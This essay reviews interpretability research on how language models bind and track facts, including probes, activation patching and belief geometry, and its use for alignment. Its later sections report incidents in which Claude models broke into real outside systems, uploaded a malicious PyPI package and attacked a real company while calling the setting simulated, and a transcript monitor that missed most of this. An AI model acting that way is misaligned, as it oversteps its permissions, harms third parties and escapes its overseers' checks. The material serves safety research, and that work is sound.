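A story introduces new facts, and a reader has to keep track of which belong together. Researchers call this binding. If Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee, the reader must connect coffee with Carla and the cup. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how Llama-3-70B-Instruct does this in similar short stories when answering questions about what a character believes. Carla did not see Bob fill the bottle, so the right answer to "What does Carla think the bottle contains?" is "unknown".

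According to their account, the model answers a question about Carla's cup in four steps:

1. It marks each character, object and drink by its order of appearance. Carla is the second character, the cup is the second object, and coffee is the second drink.
2. It copies the markers for Carla and the cup to the position of the word "coffee", next to coffee's own marker.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their markers to the last position in the prompt. Attention then finds the drink whose copies match and retrieves that drink's marker, "second drink".
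4. In later layers, attention uses this marker to find the word itself and retrieves "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 "lookbacks". In each, the model stores information at an earlier word and retrieves it when a matching marker appears, as a program follows a pointer to a memory address.

The main evidence comes from patching. The researchers wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, then copied the activation at the last position from the second story into the first. Copying it in the final layers made the model answer "tea", as one would expect if the activation already contained the answer. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer". Beer is the wrong answer in both stories, but it is the first drink in the original story, so the result makes sense if those layers contain the marker "first drink". A model that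 only carried the word "tea" or "coffee" through these layers would not produce this result.

The researchers used other patches to locate the earlier steps. When they swapped the markers stored at the two drinks in layers 33 to 38, the model answered with the other drink. They could also switch the answer by swapping the markers at the characters and objects in layers 20 to 34, as long as they held the activations at the drinks fixed.

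When the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, the model also has to treat Bob as knowing what she knows. Patching the sentence about what Bob can see changed the answer when done in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question changed it when done after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither patch changed the answer alone, but both together did. A lookback predicts this, because patching only one side leaves two markers that no longer match. The evidence suggests that the model retrieves the marker for the character Bob can see in this step, but this is less certain.

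These patches explain far more about how the model works than a probe score would, but they cover a narrow case. Each experiment used 80 stories about which the model already answered questions correctly. Each story had two characters and two objects, and each object was filled only once. The researchers report the same mechanism in Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-405B and a second set of stories. Tang and colleagues found something similar in CodeLlama-13B for instructions that put a new object in a box. The model passes on the object's position in the text, using the same subspace as for objects in the opening description. Tracking a situation takes more than a mechanism for finding facts, because later sentences can make an earlier fact false.

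### Correct facts behind wrong answers

If a model stores bindings in its activations, we should be able to read them out without asking the model a question. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) does this with Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama-2 trained to follow instructions. Given "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru", the method returns LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and LivesIn(Bob, Peru).

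Simple probes first identify the names, countries, occupations and foods in the text. The difficult part is to match them. Feng and colleagues began by erasing the binding. They moved the activations for Alice and Bob to the midpoint along the direction that distinguishes the first person from the second, and did the same for Laos and Peru. The model then had to guess, and gave the right country a probability of 0.5. Next they asked which small changes would restore the binding. Let F(x, y) be the average probability of the right answer after a change x to the activations for the people and a change y to those for the countries. The matrix

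H = ∂²F / ∂x∂y

shows which pairs of changes raise that probability when made together. Its strongest directions form what the researchers call the binding subspace, and the method matches each country to the name most similar to it within that subspace. As a causal test, they exchanged this part of the activations between two people, which also exchanged their attributes. The subspace worked for texts about three people, although they had calculated it from texts about two.

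The probes were trained only on simple template sentences, but they also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. Their accuracy, measured by the overlap between the decoded statements and the true ones, was within 10% of the accuracy from questioning the model directly.

Feng and colleagues then tested three situations where the model's answers do not match the text: instructions planted in the prompt, a hidden trigger trained into the model, and gender stereotypes about occupations. In all three, the decoded statements were more faithful to the text than the answers. The model had evidently bound the right job to the right person, but a later part of the computation led to a different answer. The researchers had not trained the probes on any of these situations, so the probes could not have learned to correct the errors.

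A separate program pairs the names with the attributes, so the method does some of the assembly itself. It also needs fixed lists of names, countries, jobs and foods, and covers only facts that never change. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) cautions that if a probe succeeds on questions that a model gets wrong, the activations contain information about the right answer, but this doesn't explain why the model chose another one. The model's output scores might contain the same information, for instance if the right answer came a close second.

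It is unclear how often a model represents the correct fact when it gives a wrong answer. The full title of *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) ends with "Mostly Not". Feng and colleagues chose situations designed to separate a model's answers from the text, so their result does not imply that the model represents the correct fact for most wrong answers.

### Counting characters in a line

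The most complete account of how a production model tracks a variable is about line breaks. Much of the text on the internet has a fixed line width, so a model that predicts this text must predict where the lines break. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, since replaced by much stronger models, does this. In one prompt, the lines are up to 50 characters wide and the current line has reached 42. The next word would be "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. The model receives only token numbers, which don't include the length of a word or a line.

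After the second layer, a linear probe predicted the number of characters in the line so far with an R² of 0.985. But when the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve that needed six dimensions. The probe's success could therefore have misled them into concluding that the model stores the count along a straight line. The choice of probe could also have misled researchers in the Othello work, because the probe trained on black-and-white labels failed.

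Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise between a straight line and a separate dimension for each count. Placing 150 distinguishable counts on a line would require either very long vectors or very small gaps, and giving each count its own dimension would take up too much of the residual stream. A curve in a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart while the vectors stay about the same length. A model can also rotate a curve, which makes comparison easier.

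In the first two layers, several attention heads each make a rough estimate of the character count from the number of tokens since the last line break, an average token length of about four characters, and a correction for long or short words. These estimates add up to the curve that represents the count. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads over two layers raise this to 0.97. The model therefore computes the count in parallel, like the toy transformers that followed automata by shortcuts, rather than adding each word's length to a running total.

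In the second stage, other heads compare the count with the width of earlier lines. Each head rotates one curve so that a count lines up with a slightly larger width, and therefore responds most strongly when a certain number of characters remain. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the characters remaining. The model represents this number and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, the boundary that the researchers derived from average activations scored 0.91 at separating the two cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

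Two kinds of intervention support this account. Removing the six-dimensional subspace greatly increased the model's loss when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. Replacing the part of the activation that encodes a count of 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line before "aluminum". The researchers also noticed that some counting heads attend to "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes, and used their account to predict an error. When they inserted "@@" into the prompt without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it and the model was much less likely to break the line. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

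A model can count well without its representation coming close to the shape researchers expect, so the exact shape of the curve may matter less than its function. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted an idealised helix to a base model's representation of counts from 20 to 300 and found an R² of 0.18. Fine-tuning that model on line breaking produced an average error of 4.6 characters and barely changed the fit (0.19). Fine-tuning it to match the helix improved the fit to 0.34, but the error was larger, at 7.3 characters.

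### Where models lose track

Language models often make errors when a text keeps changing the situation it describes. Tang and colleagues predicted two further errors from the removal tag, which marks an object as removed no matter which box it is in.

If the text says to remove a hat from Box 0 when the hat is in Box 3, nothing should change. CodeLlama-13B still omitted the hat from Box 3's contents in 84% of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. When the text removed a peach from one box and later put it in another, CodeLlama-13B omitted the peach from the new box's contents in 62% of cases, but Llama-3.1-70B did so in only 1%. The larger model therefore has some way to handle the order of events, which a permanent tag would not provide.

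The same experiments include a clear case of a model representing information it does not use. Probes could detect that an object had been removed from a particular box, and worked best at the token for the box number. Erasing the information there had no effect on the answer, but erasing it at the token for the object did. The model thus relied on the cruder record at the object token, which does not specify the box. The record at the box number also became harder to decode as the number of instructions grew, so it might not have supported long sequences of updates.

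Performance depends heavily on the task and the model. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that small models can do better than people at tracking entities in naturalistic stories. Stories usually give more clues than lists of instructions, since they repeat names and mostly describe plausible events. The much stronger models tested on StateBench, however, fell to chance on long series of additions and swaps.

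### How this compares with Othello

In Othello-GPT, a linear probe can recover nearly the whole board after every move. None of the language models comes close to this for a changing situation. The closest is T5 on TextWorld, where the probe recovered the complete situation about half the time. The difference in training probably explains much of the gap, since the next word rarely depends on the whole situation the way a random Othello move depends on the board. A left-to-right model can also look back at earlier sentences when a question comes up, so it may have less need to keep track of the whole situation as it reads.

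The evidence that models use what they represent is at least as good for language as for Othello. The patches that produced "beer" and the edits to the character count changed specific steps in a computation and had the predicted effects. The evidence is much weaker for places and dates, where stored word associations also explain most of the probe's success.

Both kinds of model have similar weaknesses on unfamiliar inputs. Like Othello-GPT's local rules, the removal tag is usually right, because most texts mention only one hat or one pill, but it fails when a text mentions more than one. Whether a probe generalises is a separate question from whether the model does. The binding subspace carried over from templates to Spanish stories, while the map probes failed on a new continent.

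Language models, like Othello models, can represent parts of a situation and compute their answers from those parts. But the idea that a model keeps an up-to-date record of the whole situation, like an Othello board, does not carry over to the left-to-right language models that researchers have examined in this way. Those models are all considerably weaker than current ones, whose better performance could come from a more complete record, better retrieval, or writing out intermediate steps.

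### Definite states and degrees of belief

Nearly all of these studies examine facts that the text or the world fully determines, such as whether a beaker is empty or how many characters a line contains. The experiments on hidden Markov models instead tested for degrees of belief.

TextWorld comes closest to this, because a player who has not explored every room cannot know everything about the game. The probe could label a statement true, false or unknown. But "unknown" covers both statements that are almost certainly true and ones that are almost certainly false, so the probe cannot test for a belief state. The "unknown" answers in the stories about Bob and Carla describe a character's ignorance, while the reader is not uncertain.

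Probes for the character count were typically off by about five characters, so the model's estimate is imprecise. The model could in principle also represent graded uncertainty about the count, but an imprecise estimate doesn't show that it does. Gurnee and colleagues list how the model handles uncertainty in its count among the questions they did not study.

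## What would make toy results useful for alignment

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend and to detect when they don't. Researchers could use a theory of prediction to decide what to look for inside a model. Linear maps from activations to beliefs might show what a model represents as true, even when its output suggests otherwise. Researchers can also test interpretability tools on toy networks. This use is the most secure because it doesn't require language to resemble a hidden Markov model.

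### Simplex's case

Simplex emphasises that the theory predicted the Mess3 fractal, even though the token strings don't look like a fractal. A researcher searching the activations for familiar variables would have had no reason to look for one. Adam Shai told Filan he hoped the same method would explain why linear probes recover some properties of an Othello board and miss others. Researchers found the "mine" and "yours" labels by experiment, after the "black" and "white" labels had misled them. A theory that supplied the right labels beforehand would have been more useful.

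Simplex also suggests treating the different personas in training text as alternative sources, like the two Mess3 processes in a mixture. A prompt would then make some personas more probable and others less so. If a harmful persona corresponded to a known region of the activations, developers might be able to see its probability rise before the persona affected the model's behaviour. Shai and colleagues add that if a model represents separate parts of the world in separate subspaces, developers could learn which behaviours they can change independently.

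Paul Riechers, one of the founders, told Filan that the theory is a foundation for asking better questions, not "the answer to understanding all of interpretability and AI safety".

### From predictors to agents

The theory describes networks that minimise next-token loss, but developers then train their models with reinforcement learning, which rewards the results of actions. A distinction that improves prediction may not affect reward, and the model may stop using it. Probes may not reveal this change, because a probe's score can stay high after a network largely stops using the information, as Li, Zheng and colleagues found in toy networks.

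An agent also writes much of the text it reads. After writing a page of reasoning that a website is fake, it will probably call the site fake in the next paragraph too, whether or not it is. Representing what the writer thinks as well as what is true therefore helps a model predict the text, and Llama represented both in the stories about Bob and Carla. A probe trained on such transcripts could find the writer's apparent opinion, which may differ from the model's own prediction of what will happen.

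The variables that matter most for safety also lack the labels that toy sources provide. Nobody can calculate how strongly an ideal reader should believe that a user is lying, just as Levinson had no correct beliefs to compare with the shapes found in Gemma. Whether the model is in a test or acting in the real world is a partial exception, because developers usually know which is true.

### Test or real

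*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four cases in which the company's models broke into outside systems during security exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation.

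A toy version of this situation could use two sources that emit the same tokens, one standing for a test and the other for a live system. An ideal observer would update the odds that the system is live by

P(live | evidence) / P(test | evidence) = P(live) / P(test) × r₁ × r₂ × …

where each r is how many times likelier an observation is in a live system than in a test, given everything seen before. Suppose only 1% of training sequences are live, so the odds start at 1/99. Four observations that are each five times likelier in a live system raise the odds to 625/99, a probability of 86%. But if the test perfectly imitates a live system, every r is 1 and the probability stays at 1% however much the observer sees.

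This example shows why it is hard to tell whether a model has weighed evidence badly. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, which may incline a model to assume it is in one. An ideal observer trained on the same mixture would start with the same inclination. How quickly that observer should change its mind depends on how realistic simulations can be, which nobody has quantified.

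Anthropic's best-known comparison has this problem. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result that a program or website had returned during the incident, without the preceding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated its evidence as real in only 1% of cases, called it simulated in 72% and did not address the question in 27%. But the copies had not read the prompt, which said there was no internet access. An ideal observer would take that statement into account, so some of the gap could be reasonable.

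Other results fit an ideal observer less well. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged this in about 88% of answers. By action 250, the figure had fallen to about 15%, although signs of a real network kept arriving. The figure later jumped from near zero to about 40% after the transcript was condensed to save space. The model also acknowledged possible harm twice as often (27% compared with 13%) when Anthropic told it that its answer would stay private. This difference may reflect what the model was willing to report rather than what it believed.

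### What would count as finding the variable

If a deployed model represented test and live settings as toy transformers represent a mixture, a linear map from its activations should recover the probability that the setting is live. Different evidence that justifies the same probability should give the same value under this map. In the telescoping geometry that Ray and colleagues found, the activations for each source shrink in proportion to its probability. When the model assigns 99% probability to being in a test, the activations that encode its beliefs about the state of a live system should therefore be only a hundredth of their full size, and a probe could easily miss them. A model that almost never saw live systems in training might not represent the distinction at all, much as the network trained on two Othello games mostly represented one board when both were possible.

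Researchers would need transcripts in which the true setting can differ from the one described in the prompt and the one described in the model's reasoning. For instance, they could connect a model to a harmless live website while telling it the site was simulated, and to a convincing copy while telling it the site was live. They would not know the ideal probability that the site is live in either case, but they would know whether a piece of evidence should raise or lower it. A security certificate that matches the real company's published fingerprint, for example, should raise it.

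A useful intervention would change the activations thought to encode the model's belief about whether its environment is real or simulated, then measure the probabilities it assigns to what the environment returns next. For example, after an upload to the real PyPI, outside security scanners are likely to install the package, which a simple simulation might not reproduce. If changing the activations raised the probability the model assigns to such installs, this would be evidence that it uses the representation as a belief about its surroundings. The model's choice of action is a less direct measure because it also depends on the model's goals.

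The internal evidence from the incidents falls well short of this. Anthropic examined 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to its environment as simulated, using natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into written explanations. For 44 of the actions, the explanations indicated that something was real, but the model's nearby text did not. A second tool compares activations with those that usually precede a given word. It found signs of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched text. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive, partly because the written explanations can be made up.

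The word "real" is also ambiguous here. One explanation described a "real" payment page loading, which could mean only that the page worked. It would help to know how often the same tool produces such explanations in simulated runs.

Simulated follow-up tests cannot show whether a model is biased toward concluding that its environment is simulated, because an unbiased model could correctly reach the same conclusion. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of these tests, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated.

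### What a belief leaves open about an aim

Suppose an agent proceeds with a risky action whenever

b > p × c

where b is how much it values finishing the task, p is its probability that the system is real, and c is how much it would mind harming a real system. Set b to 1. An agent with p = 0.05 and c = 10 proceeds, because 1 is greater than 0.5. An agent with p = 0.9 and c = 0.5 also proceeds, because 1 is greater than 0.45. Convincing both agents that the system is real would stop only the one that cares about the harm. A perfect readout of p could not distinguish between them without further evidence about c.

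Anthropic's experiments with edited transcripts provide some of that evidence. Just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, stronger signs of a real network raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. When a line in the program's output stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative. Under the formula, an agent would behave this way if c were only slightly larger than b, because it would stop only when almost certain that the target was real. The weaker signs may also have changed what the model wrote more than what it believed.

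Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly the same as its fictional target's. When asked, it said 89% of the time that the company was real, but 75% of the time that it was authorised to enter the system. Adding a domain record that showed a long-established business hardly changed how often it interacted with the company's site (69% before and 67% after). A notice prohibiting access reduced this to 23%, and a more forceful instruction from the user reduced it to zero. A perfect probe for distinguishing tests from real situations would have shown that Opus 4.7 knew the company was real, but its behaviour depended more on whether it thought it had permission.

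### Checking tools where the answer is known

An interpretability tool that fails on a network with known contents is unlikely to be reliable on one with unknown contents. Success is weaker evidence of reliability than failure is of unreliability, because the second network may contain structures that the test did not include.

Sparse autoencoders are an obvious candidate for such tests. The usual argument for them assumes that a network with enough dimensions would give every concept its own perpendicular direction. Shai and colleagues argue that belief geometry contradicts this assumption. Similar beliefs lie close together because they lead to similar predictions, and extra dimensions would not cause the network to separate them.

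To test for this kind of structure, Bhalla and colleagues generated 48 shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, and placed each in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. They made each data point by adding together points from a few shapes, then trained SAEs with 512 latents on this data. Ideally, a small fixed group of latents would span each shape's subspace and stay active wherever a point lay on the shape. They prove that an idealised decoder achieves this for a shape spanning k dimensions if the right k latents exist, the reconstruction error is low, and no two latents' directions overlap by more than about 1/(2k − 1). This limit is a third for a circle, which spans two dimensions, and about 0.09 for a curve in six dimensions, like Claude's representation of character counts.

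The trained SAEs came closest to this ideal when about four latents could be active at once. With fewer, they split each shape among unrelated latents, and with more, they spread it over many redundant ones, as SAEs also do in Llama. Most of the geometry survived in both cases, but no single latent revealed it. Bhalla and colleagues could still reassemble the artificial shapes by finding latents that were active together more or less often than their individual frequencies would predict. In Llama, they used the same method to find a previously unknown structure related to measurement error in scientific text. But they call the method unreliable there, because many latents respond to several things at once.

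X tested a tool for extracting a diagram of a network's states and the moves between them. X clustered the activations as in the earlier causal test, counted how often the network moved from each cluster to every other, and compared the result with the HMM's true transition matrix. Lower values in the table are better.

| Source of the states | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
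| SAE on the trained network | 0.117 | 0.258 | 0.416 |
| Untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Random states | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |

In the easy version, the method recovered nearly the same diagram from an untrained network. Without the true matrix and this untrained control, a researcher could easily have presented the diagram as the trained network's world model. Training clearly improved the result only in the medium version. The SAE did not help in any version, but this is weak evidence against SAEs in general, because this one had only 128 latents and was trained for just two passes over the data.

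Researchers could test the written explanations that Anthropic used in a similar way. These explanations need a model that reads ordinary language, so an HMM with arbitrary tokens would not work. Jerpelea's method of planting a hidden variable in natural-looking text would give researchers known beliefs to compare with the explanations, including when the text never mentions the variable.

### Fractured representations

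Even a reliable tool may find less order in a large model than in a toy one. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that draw the same picture. Each network receives a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so every neuron's activity can also be drawn as a picture. Some networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved images by repeatedly choosing which ones to breed. The researchers trained others by gradient descent to reproduce a finished Picbreeder image, such as a skull.

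The evolved and trained networks produced almost identical images, but their neurons differed. The evolved networks built the image from simple, regular patterns, and changing their weights tended to vary recognisable features. Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks fractured, meaning that they split one concept into disconnected pieces, and entangled, meaning that changing one feature also disturbed unrelated ones. If a language model is fractured, it might represent "this is real" separately in hacking exercises, online shopping and medical advice. A probe trained in one setting would then fail in the others without warning.

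*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that two such networks can be indistinguishable on observed data and still respond differently to interventions. Starting with well-separated variables is not enough either. In *Compositional Generalization Requires More Than Disentangled Representations* (2025), networks received an object's horizontal and vertical positions as separate inputs and had to draw the object at that location. Later layers mixed the two coordinates, and the networks did poorly on positions outside the training range.

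Shai and colleagues cite the factored representations in their toy transformers as a reason for optimism. They expect frontier models to be under much stronger pressure to factor their representations.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Othello-GPT computes its board in a fractured way, with many overlapping local rules, but represents the results in a form that a linear probe can read. A model can therefore have orderly subspaces without an orderly computation. Kumar and colleagues' evidence also comes from toy networks, each trained to draw a single image, so applying it to language models is as big an extrapolation as applying the results on HMMs.

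Later work suggests that the training method matters. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress a first network's activations, and rewarded the first for being easy to compress. Its internal patterns for a butterfly image became visibly more regular. On division modulo 97, transformers trained this way generalised to new problems in about a twelfth of the usual number of steps. Similar regular patterns emerged without the extra reward, but more slowly. Because the same method made networks more regular and quicker to train, the result bears on a reader's question to Simplex about whether research on representations might advance AI capabilities more than safety.

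### Requirements for a useful result

A toy result would be most useful if it led to a prediction about a deployed model that rival explanations do not share. Shai and colleagues had such a test in a toy network, because factored and joint representations would have different numbers of dimensions. For a probe meant to detect whether a model represents its situation as a test or as real, a rival explanation is that the probe only detects talk of simulations. Researchers should therefore state in advance what the probe will show when the prompt wrongly describes a live system as simulated.

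The controls need to match the claim. X says that a version for natural language would need a variable specified independently of the activations, final test examples not used in fitting, and checks on whether the visible text or the architecture already explains the result. For a probe that distinguishes real runs from simulated ones, researchers could fit the same probe to an untrained network and to simple features of the transcript, and measure how often the probe labels simulated runs "real".

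An intervention on a model's activations should change its later outputs by roughly the amount the theory predicts. A change in behavior alone would not be enough, since a large change to the activations can disrupt almost anything. The predicted amount can be checked in a toy network, where Bayes' rule gives the correct forecast after each intervention, but the experiments on single HMMs did not include this test.

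The step from an HMM to a deployed agent is too large to take at once. Researchers could begin with a mixture of two HMMs, then plant the same hidden variable in natural-looking text. Next, they could fine-tune an open language model on computer tasks where they control the share of live systems and the quality of the simulations. If the predicted geometry disappeared at one of these steps, they would know which change to investigate.

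They would also have to repeat the measurements throughout post-training, with an intervention as well as a probe each time.

Finally, reading a belief from activations has to work better than simpler methods. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads transcripts after the fact. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning from the transcripts, the monitor flagged about 50%. A probe would have to improve on this result. It might do so in another incident, in which an internal research model attacked outside systems and the monitor flagged nothing after the reasoning was removed. Anthropic found little sign that this model had a hidden belief that its surroundings were real, so an accurate probe would probably have reported "simulated". That would still be a useful warning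 to an operator who knew the system was live.
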